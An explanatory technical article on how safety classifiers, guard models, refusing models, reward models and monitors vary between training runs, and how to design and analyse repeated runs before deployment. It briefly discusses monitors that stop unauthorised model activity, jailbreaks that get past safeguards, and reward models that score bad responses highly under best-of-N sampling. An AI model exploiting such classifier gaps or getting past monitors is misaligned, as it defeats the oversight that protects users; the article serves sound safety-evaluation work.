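# Run-to-run variability in safety classifiers and how it should shape deployment decisions

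## What varies when a safety classifier is trained again

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that labels text, or the behaviour of another AI system, as harmful or harmless. Developers train it with an algorithm that adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until the output fits a set of examples. Training involves random choices at several points. If a developer trains the same classifier twice with the same data and settings but different random choices, the two models will have different weights. They may score almost the same on a test and still label some inputs differently.

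A run is one complete execution of a training procedure and yields one trained model. The recipe is everything that defines the procedure, such as the data, architecture and settings, except its randomness. A checkpoint is the particular set of trained weights that someone tests or deploys. The training seed is the number from which the software generates a run's random choices, so training with a new seed gives a new run of the same recipe.

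### Four kinds of system

A guard model is a separate classifier that labels prompts or responses as harmful or harmless. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts guard models in front of Fable, its most capable public model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when a guard model flags a biology request, the system sends it to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, to answer instead. These checks run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, according to the company's help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

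A refusing model is a language model trained to decline harmful requests itself, so its decision appears in the reply rather than in a separate label. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes such training for Astra, a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws. Astra declines disallowed requests for help with cyberattacks, and it declines a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk. Guard models add a further layer of protection.

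A reward model scores responses, and developers train it on human or AI preferences. They usually use it to train another model. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe for the later stages of language-model training, a public reward model scores each response from the model being trained, and the training favours high scores, with the aim of making answers concise, helpful and harmless. Developers can also use a reward model after training, as in best-of-N sampling, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes. A language model writes several responses to one prompt, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Flaws in the reward model matter more as the number of responses grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad response that scores well.

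A monitor watches a deployed model's inputs, outputs or internal states and raises alarms. For example, OpenAI runs classifiers over the reasoning and actions of the model Astra, and they stop activity that looks unauthorised. Some monitors are probes, which are small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text. A probe needs very little extra computation because the language model has already done most of it. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used probes as a first stage that lets clearly harmless prompts through and passes the rest to a stronger classifier that needs more computation.

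### From a score to a decision

Most guard models and monitors produce a score, then compare it with a threshold to make a decision. The guard model in *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) gives each message 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm, and by default flags the message if any score reaches a threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold makes the classifier flag fewer messages.

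Two error rates describe the result. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful cases that a classifier fails to flag. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that it flags. For a given set of scores, moving the threshold to lower one rate either raises the other or leaves it unchanged. The two rates also have different denominators. Harmless traffic usually far outweighs harmful traffic, so even a low false alarm rate can produce many wrong flags. For example, a rate of 1% over 100,000 harmless conversations means 1,000 wrong flags.

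Where to put the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Iris serves teams that review logged conversations, so a miss leaves a violation undiscovered and a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time. Ovalle and colleagues therefore also tested it at the lowest threshold that flags no more than 5% of safe items. They advise teams to choose a threshold using a labelled sample of their own conversations, since false alarm rates on live traffic may differ from those on a benchmark. The difference in harm was much larger for Fable 5's biology classifier, because a single miss could be catastrophic. Anthropic therefore accepted the false alarms and launched it with a boundary so broad that it blocked almost all biology questions.

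A model that refuses harmful requests can make the same two errors, though it has no threshold to adjust. A miss is a harmful answer, and a false alarm is a refusal of a harmless request. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra on both in its *Safety overview* (2026). Many replies fall between an answer and a refusal, so a person or another model has to grade them before anyone can count errors. A reward model's basic error is scoring a worse response above a better one.

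### Where the randomness comes from

*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists the main sources of variation between training runs. Before training begins, the software sets the weights to small random numbers. It then shuffles the training examples and feeds them to the model in small batches, adjusting the weights after each. Each adjustment depends on the weights left by the previous one, so a different order leads to different adjustments. Many training recipes also use dropout, which sets a random selection of the model's internal outputs to zero at each step to keep the model from relying on a few of them.

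Most safety classifiers start from an already trained language model, which narrows the first source of variation, the random starting weights. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) adapted BERT, an early language model from Google, to several classification tasks. Only 2,048 of its 340 million weights, those in a new final layer, started from random values. The researchers used one seed for that layer and another for the order of the data, so they could vary each separately. Other experimenters use a single seed for everything, so "we changed the seed" can mean different things in different papers.

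The last source of variation is hardware arithmetic. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, illustrates this with numbers rounded to three significant digits. 1,230 plus 4 is 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. Adding the two fours first gives a total of 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

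Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums among many units that work at the same time. In the training step that computes how each weight should change, widely used code adds the partial results in whatever order the units finish, as Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *DASH*. The seed doesn't control that order, so it can differ between two runs with the same seed on the same machine. To prevent this, engineers have to force a fixed order, which reduces the step's throughput by up to 37.9% in one common implementation.

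A rounding error in the last digit can affect a classifier's decisions because training adjusts the weights thousands of times, each time starting from the weights the previous adjustment left. Summers and Dinneen call this process unstable, meaning that a tiny difference in the weights at the start can grow into a large one by the end. A rounding difference can therefore have much the same effect as a new seed.

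With enough engineering, a training run can repeat exactly. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese language model, as deterministic from end to end. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) call a computation deterministic if it gives the same result each time on the same machine and software, and reproducible only if the result is also identical, bit for bit, on different hardware. Ordinary seeds don't make a run reproducible in this sense, because an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple GPU and a conventional processor each turn the same seed into a different sequence of random numbers.

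Repeating a training run exactly is useful for finding faults and for auditing, but it does not show how much a recipe's results vary. Rerunning seed 1 reproduces the seed 1 checkpoint and gives no information about the checkpoint that seed 2 would have produced. There is also no particular reason to treat seed 1 as representative of the recipe.

Some variation does not come from training. A language model usually picks each word by a random draw, and the sampling seed fixes those draws without changing any weights. The same model may therefore refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. Thinking Machines show that a served model's replies can change even with the random draws switched off, because the server processes requests in groups, and the size of the group can alter the order in which numbers are added. Comparing two such models on one attempt per prompt mixes this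 variation with any differences produced by training.

### Equal accuracy, different decisions

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a guard model twice, changing only the seed, and tests both copies on 1,000 harmful prompts. Each copy misses 40 prompts, a miss rate of 4%, but only 25 of the misses are shared. Each copy also misses 15 prompts that the other catches, so the two disagree on 30 prompts.

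| | Copy B flags | Copy B misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy A flags** | 945 | 15 |
| **Copy A misses** | 15 | 25 |

The miss rates don't show how often the copies disagree. With 40 misses each, they could disagree on anywhere from 0 prompts, if they missed the same ones, to 80, if their misses didn't overlap. Measuring the disagreement requires comparing their results prompt by prompt.

The two copies disagree because many settings of the weights fit the training examples about equally well, and the random choices in training help decide which setting a run reaches. When the training examples clearly indicate how to classify a prompt, both copies give it nearly the same score. When the examples are less clear, copy A might give 0.52 and copy B 0.47, which leads to opposite decisions at a threshold of 0.5. Over many prompts, these differences go in both directions and largely cancel, so the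 averages can stay equal.

*Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024) uses the established term "predictive multiplicity" for cases where several models perform equally well on average but give conflicting labels to the same content. The paper focuses mainly on people whose posts a platform removes. It compares the classifier to a judge who flips a coin, because the platform could give no reason for a removal that another seed would have reversed. A platform using copy B would make just as many mistakes, which is a fair reply for someone who cares only about the total, but it does not help the person whose harmless post copy A removed.

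In misuse prevention, the total number of misses matters more, but it still matters which prompts the classifier misses. If most of the 15 prompts that only copy A misses were about the same toxin, copy A would have a gap in one dangerous subject that its 4% miss rate does not show.

### Approving a checkpoint and approving a recipe

Language model researchers met this problem early because many of their findings about BERT rested on a single released checkpoint. In response, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, trained 25 copies that differed in starting weights and data order. They argued that a test of one checkpoint supports conclusions about that checkpoint, but that conclusions about the training procedure require more than one run.

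Approving a checkpoint of a safety classifier, meaning one trained copy, is different from approving the recipe used to train it. The checkpoint only has to be good enough to deploy, while the recipe has to reliably produce copies that are good enough.

If the checkpoint that passed the test is deployed with the same threshold, variation between training runs does not make its test result wrong. Copy A missed 40 of 1,000 prompts, and it would still have missed 40 if a third copy had missed 90. Other reasons to doubt the figure do not depend on randomness in training. A different thousand prompts would have given a somewhat different count, which is test noise, and real attackers may write prompts unlike any in the test.

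Variation between runs matters when a claim covers more than the tested checkpoint. The clearest example is a comparison of training recipes. Suppose a developer trains one classifier with new data and one without, and the miss rate is 3% with the new data and 4% without it. The data may have helped, or the difference may be due to chance, and the developer can't tell which from one run of each. Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifiers under several data orders and averaged the scores for this sort of reason.

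Retraining a deployed classifier raises the same problem. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what its biology classifier should block, made new training data from them and retrained the classifier. The new copy differs from the old one both because its rules and training data changed and because it came from a new training run. Anthropic checked that it still flagged harmful content. That check would be necessary even after retraining on identical data, because the old copy's test results do not apply to the new one. Even if the average result is unchanged, the new copy may miss some attacks that the old one caught. OpenAI retests its safeguards against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around them) that it found in earlier rounds.

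If a developer trains ten copies of a classifier and deploys the one with the fewest misses, that copy probably came first partly because it is better and partly because it was lucky with the test prompts. Its score therefore probably overstates its quality, and only a test on fresh prompts will give a fair estimate. Even that estimate applies only to the chosen copy. Another run of the same recipe will more likely perform like a typical copy among the ten than like the best one.

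Published results describe a particular trained checkpoint. Ovalle and colleagues released the weights of Iris, so a team that downloads them has the checkpoint behind the published numbers and need not worry about seeds, only about whether its own conversations resemble the benchmark. A team that trains its own copy from a published recipe, or trains the released weights further, has a new run that nobody has tested. Customers of a hosted service may not know whether they are using the tested checkpoint or a new one. When Anthropic updated its biology classifier on August 6, 2026, the new version went first to the company's own apps and platform, and Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds were to follow, according to Anthropic's help page. Until those clouds were updated, customers using the same Fable model had different classifiers depending on where they had bought access.

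## Planning the repeated runs

Judging a recipe takes several runs, and the planner has to decide what to vary between them. A developer who changes only the order of the training data will learn how much data order matters but nothing about the other sources of randomness. Researchers in educational testing developed generalizability theory to deal with the same problem in exam marks, which depend on the question and the marker as well as the student. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial for people who use language models as markers, applies the theory in two steps. A small pilot experiment estimates the variance from each source. The planner then uses those estimates to calculate how precise a larger experiment would be before running it.

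### Which sources to vary

Most safety classifiers go through two stages of training. In pretraining, a developer produces a base model by training a language model to predict text from a very large collection. In fine-tuning, the same or another developer trains the base model further on a much smaller set of safety examples. Chance affects both stages and the testing that follows.

| Source | What to change | What the result then covers |
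|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | Start from a base model pretrained with another seed | A retrained base model |
| Starting weights of added layers | The seed for the new layers | Fine-tuning again on the same base |
| Data order | The seed for shuffling | Fine-tuning again on the same data |
| Training subset | Draw a new sample of training examples | Collecting similar data again |
| Sampling seed | The seed for the model's replies | Another attempt at the same prompt |
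| Judge | The person or model that grades replies | Other acceptable judges |
| Hardware | Rerun with every seed fixed | Differences in arithmetic alone |

The team's claim determines which sources of variation to include in the repeated runs. If the recipe specifies one downloaded base model and every future copy will start from it, the team can keep that model fixed. If the team wants today's result to hold after someone pretrains the base model again, it has to include several pretraining runs.

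To isolate the effect of the training subset, a planner should keep the test set fixed across runs. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source of variation at a time, 200 times each, on five tasks. Resampling the data produced the most variance, and changing the starting weights generally produced less than half as much. But their resampling changed the test items along with the training items, and the spread was about what the size of the test set alone would produce.

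Measuring the variation caused by hardware rarely requires many separate runs. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained the same image generator 24 times with every seed fixed. The standard deviation of its quality score was 0.047, compared with 0.438 when all the seeds changed. The weights still ended up 5 to 6% apart, so individual images may have differed more than the average score did. Scores can also depend on the machine used for testing. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested one model on five computing clusters and found that its score on a 30-question mathematics test varied by up to 8%. The simplest precaution is to test every checkpoint on the same machines.

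A strict judge counts more of a refusing model's replies as harmful in every run alike, which raises all the miss rates but leaves their order unchanged. Judges can also rank the runs differently. Only differences in ranking harm a comparison between recipes, but both effects matter when a developer checks a miss rate against a fixed limit such as 5%. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot that uses a broad set of plausible judges and compares them with human labels where these exist. A developer who will only ever use one judge can hold it fixed, but the result then applies only to that judge's standard of harm.

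### Crossed and nested designs

In a crossed design, the experimenter combines every setting of one source of variation with every setting of another. In a nested design, each setting of one source has its own settings of the other. The experimenter can calculate each source's share of the variance with either design.

Suppose a developer has three base models that differ only in their pretraining seed. The developer fine-tunes each one with the same four seeds, then tests each of the 12 checkpoints five times with new sampling seeds. Pretraining runs and fine-tuning seeds are crossed, and the evaluations are nested within checkpoints. These hypothetical miss rates are averages over each checkpoint's five evaluations:

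| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Base A** | 3% | 6% | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| **Base B** | 8% | 11% | 9% | 8% | 9% |
| **Base C** | 8% | 5% | 7% | 8% | 7% |

The 60 evaluations allow three comparisons. The last column of the next table gives variances in squared percentage points. The variance for repeated evaluations is an assumption, since the averages above don't show it.

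| Comparison | What it isolates | Degrees of freedom | Observed variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five evaluations of one checkpoint | Sampling seed | 48 | 2.5 |
| Four checkpoints from one base | Fine-tuning seed, once evaluation noise is subtracted | 9 | 2.0 |
| Averages of the three bases | Pretraining run, once both other sources are subtracted | 2 | 4.0 |

The subtraction starts with repeated evaluation, which has a variance of 2.5. Each checkpoint's average covers five evaluations, so it still contains a fifth of that variance, or 0.5. Subtracting this from the variance of 2.0 among checkpoint averages within a base model leaves 1.5 for the fine-tuning seed. Each base model's average covers four checkpoints, so it contains a quarter of the 2.0, again 0.5. Subtracting this from the variance of 4.0 among base-model averages leaves 3.5 for the pretraining run. The total variance for one evaluation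 of one new run is 3.5 + 1.5 + 2.5 = 7.5. Pretraining accounts for 47% of it, fine-tuning for 20% and repeated evaluation for 33%. A guard model that always gives the same text the same score has no evaluation variance, so it needs only one evaluation per checkpoint.

These components also show where more work would help. With P pretraining runs, F fine-tuning seeds on each and R evaluations of each checkpoint, the variance of the overall average is 3.5/P + 1.5/(P × F) + 2.5/(P × F × R). For the design above, the variance is 1.33, which gives a standard error of 1.15 points. Doubling the evaluations to ten per checkpoint would reduce the variance only to 1.31. Using six base models with two seeds each would reduce it to 0.75 with the same 12 fine-tuning runs, but would require three more pretraining runs.

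A nested design would have used different fine-tuning seeds for each base model and given similar shares. Crossing also shows whether a seed has a consistent effect across base models. Here it does not, since seed 2 gives the worst result on base B and the best on base C. A seed chosen for its result on one base model may therefore do badly on another.

Dodge and colleagues provided the template for this kind of experiment in 2020. They trained BERT with every combination of 25 sets of starting weights for the added layer and 25 data orders on each of three small tasks, and with 15 of each on a larger task, for 2,100 runs in all. They concluded that the two sources contribute about equally to the variation in results. Their numbers also suggest that neither has much effect by itself. On a paraphrase recognition task, the standard deviation was 0.061 across all the runs. It averaged 0.058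 among runs with the same starting weights and 0.059 among runs with the same data order. If two equal effects had simply added up, fixing one would have reduced the standard deviation to about 0.043. Most of the variance therefore came from the particular combination of weights and order, or from hardware. The experiment cannot separate these two causes because each combination ran only once.

Interactions like this make it risky to vary one source at a time and then add up the results. Dufour and colleagues separately varied the starting weights, the data order and the random noise used in training image generators. The three variances add up to 129% of the variance they found when everything changed together, because each one also includes that source's interactions with the others. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar result for a language model with 300 million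 weights. The standard deviation of its final error was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did, though these figures are rough because each condition had only five models. A developer who fixes one source in production should expect a smaller gain in stability than that source's separate variance suggests.

### The pretraining lottery

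BERT experiments that start from a single base model can't measure how much results vary with the pretraining run. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, repeated pretraining, which was feasible because their models were tiny. They pretrained 278 models on text about the geometry of 5,175 cities, changing only the starting weights and data order. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. In each fine-tuning question, the cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world, while the test questions mixed the two regions. Test accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, although all the models had finished pretraining with nearly the same error.

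To compare pretraining with fine-tuning, Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 seeds each, changing only the data order. The pretraining run accounted for 89.9% of the variance in the outcome. That share is probably too high for a typical set of runs, because they had picked the seven models to cover the whole range from worst to best. When they repeated the experiment with 43 randomly chosen pretraining runs and ten fine-tuning seeds each, the share was 73.6%, which is the better figure for planning.

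They also combined each set of starting weights from ten pretraining runs with each run's data order, making 100 models. A run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights or its data order would do in other combinations. The weights from the best run averaged only 0.15 when paired with other orders, so a developer could not have reused a lucky set of starting weights. Dodge and colleagues had found one set that ranked in the top three on all four of their tasks, but it included only the weights of the small added layer. Yang and Park trained each combination once, so some of the apparent interaction between starting weights and data order may be hardware noise.

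It is unclear how far this carries over to a real guard model, because the tiny models had six layers, each 128 numbers wide, and the task was artificial. Yang and Park also fine-tuned Pythia, a family of public language models with ten pretraining runs at each of several sizes. Accuracy on held-out questions that required combining two facts ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 at 160 million weights and from 0.30 to 0.54 at 410 million. They used one fine-tuning seed here, so the ranges don't show how much of the variation came from pretraining. Whether the effect persists in much larger models is unknown.

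However, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), which compares jailbreaks across pretraining runs, cites earlier work on BERT in which a new pretraining seed changed fewer predictions than a new fine-tuning seed. This result may differ from that of the city experiment because the two measure different things. In the city experiment, most models did well on questions like those in their fine-tuning data, with a median accuracy of 0.89, and the large differences appeared on unfamiliar kinds of questions. If safety classifiers behave similarly, pretraining would matter most for attacks unlike the training examples, and an ordinary test set would not show this effect. A pilot should therefore include some attacks of a kind the developer kept out of training.

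### Repeated evaluations and repeated training

Authors use the word "run" for both a training run and a repeated test of a finished model. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) studied repeated tests. They gave 500 programming problems to AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, and repeated the whole test ten times in each of 12 set-ups without changing any weights. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across the set-ups. Scores still varied when they switched off the random choice of words. In one case, two attempts began with the same 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), then diverged by a phrase and searched different parts of the code. Only one of the attempts fixed the bug.

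Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a typical set-up needs nine repeated tests of each agent to detect a 2-point difference, and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. Scores vary more when a test has fewer questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across 20 sampling seeds, with the largest on tests of 30 or 40 questions. They recommend at least ten repetitions. Repeating a test gives a better estimate of one checkpoint's score, but no number of repetitions can show what another training run would have produced.

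In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe fine-tuning language models to reason in Greek. They had spent weeks building new training sets to improve the score when they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed for the starting weights of the added parts and the data order. On the same 1,000 questions, with no random choice of words, the three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured from single runs, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

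Training variation was reported to be about twice the sampling error, which is plus or minus 3.4 points with 1,000 questions. Three runs are too few to estimate that ratio precisely. The standard deviation between them is 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Even the bottom of that interval is above the sampling error's standard deviation of 1.7 points, so the finding that training variation is larger seems fairly safe for this configuration. Other measures varied by different amounts across the same three runs. All three runs reasoned almost entirely in Greek, but the share of answers in the wrong format ranged from 3% to 41%. Because a recipe can be stable on one measure and erratic on another, the pilot has to use the measure that the decision depends on.

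The balance can also shift when the training data changes. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image generators with five training seeds and tested each with five generation seeds, recording how often they produced unsafe images. The training seed explained 6% of the variance when 1.21% of the training images were unsafe, and 55% when none were. The interval reported for the model trained without unsafe images, 16.7% to 18.8%, is about as wide as one would expect from 25 independent measurements. But those measurements came from only five trained models, and counting each model as one measurement would make the interval about twice as wide or more. There would still be a gap between the two conditions, but a smaller gap could have disappeared.

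### How many runs

Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, repeat a common rule that five to ten seeds are enough to estimate the variance of a fine-tuned language model. The table below uses standard formulas to show how much can be learned from that many runs. The middle column gives the 95% interval for the true standard deviation between runs, as a multiple of the estimate. The right-hand column gives the largest share of future runs that could still fail a test, at 95% confidence, when every run so far has passed it.

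| Runs | Interval for the standard deviation | Possible failures if all runs pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.28 | 63% |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 26% |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.34 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 0.85 to 1.22 | just under 5% |

If five runs give a standard deviation of 1 point, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9. Five runs are therefore enough to detect a very unstable recipe, but too few to show that a recipe is stable. Ten runs narrow the range considerably, and each run after that narrows it only slightly.

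The upper limits on the failure rate in the right-hand column come from the chance that every run passes. If a share f of a recipe's runs would fail, the chance that n runs all pass is (1 − f)^n. With f at 45%, five runs would all pass about 5% of the time, so five passes cannot rule out a failure rate that high. Getting the limit below 5% takes 59 passes and no failures. Few developers will train 59 copies of a large model, and those who don't should avoid claiming, on the basis of a handful of passes, that a recipe almost never fails.

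The intervals for the standard deviation also assume that results follow a bell curve, but fine-tuning results often don't. On the three small tasks of Dodge and colleagues, some runs failed, doing little better than always guessing the most common label. The Greek results, with two scores near 76 and one near 69, may reflect a similar failure. If one run in ten fails, there is a 59% chance that a set of five runs will include no failures, and its small spread will then be falsely reassuring.

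The number of runs needed to compare two recipes depends on the size of the difference between them, and roughly quadruples when that difference is halved. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that, for a 90% chance of detecting a real difference, they would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe for a difference of 6.3 points and about 40 for 3.2 points.

Recording a rate instead of a yes-or-no verdict can reduce the number of runs needed. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained two small game-playing agents with 30 seeds each and tested every finished model on the same 64 maps, then repeated the tests three times. With one test per run, detecting a 10-point difference in success rate would take 11 pairs of runs, while detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that "acquired" the task would take 93. That verdict depends on whether two consecutive checkpoints saved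 during training reached a threshold on 32 other maps, and retesting the checkpoints changed it for 8 of one agent's 30 runs. Testing each run three times would reduce the 93 pairs to 46 but the 11 pairs only to 9, because most of the variation in success rates came from training. The number of maps limited the precision of claims about new maps, and for one agent no number of seeds could achieve a precision of 5 points. The number of test prompts limits claims about a safety classifier's performance on new prompts in the same way.

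Pairing can reduce the number of runs needed. Sellam and colleagues recommend comparing an old and a new recipe on the same set of pretrained models. A weak pretrained model then lowers both scores, so its effect mostly cancels out of the difference. Sharing only the seed number may not help. Reveron-Fonseca paired agents with different architectures by seed, and the paired differences varied about as much as they would have between unrelated runs.

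### Designs without repeated pretraining

Few teams can pretrain a large model even twice. The usual alternative is to keep one base model and change everything else in each run: the starting weights of the added layers, the data order and, where possible, the training subset. Bouthillier and colleagues favour this approach over varying a single source. In their experiments, choosing the training settings once and then randomising the other sources came close to repeating the whole procedure, with 51 times less computing. This design measures the total variation but not how much each source contributes, and it leaves out variation from the choice of settings. The results also apply only to the training recipe on that base model. If the base model is poor for the task, every run will share the weakness, so agreement between runs won't reveal it.

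Public model families can supply part of what is missing. The 25 MultiBERTs and the ten Pythia runs at each size let a team try its fine-tuning data on base models that differ only in their seed. According to Sellam and colleagues, one fine-tuning run per base model is enough to estimate the overall uncertainty, but separating the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning takes more runs. These models are much smaller than most current guard models, so the result is more a warning sign than an estimate. A team can also try base models from different companies to get some idea of how much the choice of base model matters, but this mixes the effect of the seed with differences in data and architecture.

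Developers can also save computing by stopping bad runs early, since Dodge and colleagues found that they could often recognise them well before the end. The stopping rule then becomes part of the recipe, so the developer has to use it again whenever the classifier is retrained. A report on the recipe should still count the stopped runs, because leaving them out would make the recipe look more reliable than it is and hide how many attempts a usable checkpoint takes.

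## Telling real differences between runs from test noise

Repeated runs of the same training recipe almost never get the same score, and the developer has to work out how much of the difference is real. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained 10,000 image classifiers that differed only in their seed. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, their accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Picard also trained 500 classifiers for longer, each with a different seed. The spread remained after accuracy had levelled off, and Picard concluded that some seeds are "intrinsically better than others".

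However, runs of equal quality also score differently on a finite test. Suppose a test of a guard model includes 60 borderline prompts, and each run has a one-in-five chance of missing each of them. The average run misses 12, but one run may miss 9 and another 15. This chance variation in miss rates is test noise, and it would shrink on a much longer test. The variance that would remain on an unlimited test is the between-run variance, known as tau squared in random-effects meta-analysis. Only the between-run variance means that some runs are better than others.

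### Do lucky seeds stay lucky?

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, separated real differences between runs from test noise in an experiment on CIFAR-10. Jordan trained a small image classifier for 4, 16 or 64 epochs (passes through the training data), with 60,000 runs at each length, and tested another 60,000 untrained networks. The seed determined the starting weights, the data order and the random alterations to the training images. After 64 epochs, average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

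Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves and scored every run on each. If a run beat the average on the first half only by luck, it should score about average on the second. After 4 epochs, runs that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other. After 64 epochs, this correlation had almost disappeared. The best run on the first half was no better than average on the second, and the top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points. Retraining until a high score appeared would therefore have wasted computing time.

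Similar checks elsewhere have had mixed results. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), choosing the best of 100 probe seeds on validation data reduced the error measure on test data by a median of only 0.003. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studies mathematically guaranteed resistance to small changes in the input, known as certified robustness. It reports that the correlation between two test sets was at least 0.966 for one dataset but fell to 0.311 for another.

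Any developer who keeps the result for every test item can run a split test, but the test needs many runs. With ten runs, the correlation between the halves must exceed about 0.63 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

### Independent errors

Jordan attributes the lost correlation to fully trained runs making independent errors. Once you know how often runs get each test item right, knowing that a run got one item wrong doesn't help you predict whether it got another wrong. For example, 36.2% of the 64-epoch runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five differed from this kind of prediction by more than 2 percentage points.

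If errors are independent, the variance in scores follows from the items alone. Let e be the share of runs that err on an item, and n the number of items. Then

variance between runs = sum of e(1 − e) over all items / n²

An item's variance across runs is highest, at 0.25, when half the runs get it wrong, and zero when every run gets it right or every run gets it wrong. For the 64-epoch runs, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149.

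The same calculation gives a quick way to compare two runs. The chance that two runs disagree on an item is 2e(1 − e), so if the runs are equally good, the gap between their error counts has a standard deviation of about the square root of the number of items on which they disagree. Copies A and B of the guard model in the first section disagreed on 30 prompts, which gives a standard deviation of about 5.5. A gap of 5 or 6 misses would therefore have been ordinary, while a gap of more than 11, or two standard deviations, would have suggested a real difference.

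### Estimating the between-run variance

When runs do differ in quality, their scores vary more than the independent-errors formula predicts. Jordan turns this excess into an estimate of the between-run variance. For a given run, let X_i be 1 if it errs on item i and 0 if it does not. The run's measured error rate is the average of the n values of X. The variance of an average is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts, divided by n²:

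observed variance = [sum of e_i(1 − e_i) + sum of Cov(X_i, X_j)] / n²

The second sum covers all n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different items. The covariance of two items is the share of runs that err on both, minus the share expected if the errors were unrelated, which is e_i × e_j.

Subtracting the independent-errors variance leaves the sum of the covariances divided by n². Dividing by n(n − 1) instead would give the average covariance, so the last step is to multiply by n²/[n(n − 1)], which is n/(n − 1):

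estimated between-run variance = n/(n − 1) × [observed variance − sum of e_i(1 − e_i) / n²]

Jordan's appendix also gives the estimate as a sum of covariances divided by n(n − 1)/2. That sum includes each pair twice, so the correct divisor is n(n − 1).

The average covariance equals the between-run variance because a weak run tends to err on both items of a pair. Let T be a run's true error rate, and draw two items at random. The run errs on both with probability T², so the average chance of a double error across runs is the mean of T². If errors were unrelated, it would be the square of the mean of T. The covariance is the difference between these two quantities, which is also the variance of T. Suppose half the runs have a true miss rate of 2% and half have 6%. The average chance of a double miss is (0.0004 + 0.0036)/2 = 0.0020, while the square of the 4% mean is 0.0016. The difference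 is 0.0004, or 0.02², which matches the variance because each run is 2 points from the mean.

Across the 64-epoch runs, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.033 points, compared with 0.149 for test-set accuracy. Almost all the variation Jordan saw between fully trained runs was therefore test noise.

When there are only a few runs, every variance, including those for single items, should use the number of runs minus one as its divisor. Otherwise, the item variances come out too small. With five runs, a prompt that one run misses contributes 0.20 to the sum, not 0.16. The estimate can also come out negative, which means there is no sign of real differences between the runs.

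The method also works for scores other than right or wrong, since Jordan's proof doesn't depend on the type of error. For a refusing model, each prompt's score can be the share of several sampled replies that are harmful, and the variance of that share across runs replaces e(1 − e). The formula then subtracts the sampling noise too, provided the random draws for different prompts are independent.

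Near-copies in the test set are a bigger problem, because the proof requires the items to be separate draws from a population. Many jailbreak tests reuse the same requests and templates. In the tests for *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, for instance, 1,212 of the prompts came from combining 300 harmful requests with 91 attack templates. A run that is weak against one template will miss many prompts together, and the estimator will count these misses as a general weakness. A developer can reduce the problem by averaging only the covariances between prompts that share neither a template nor a request.

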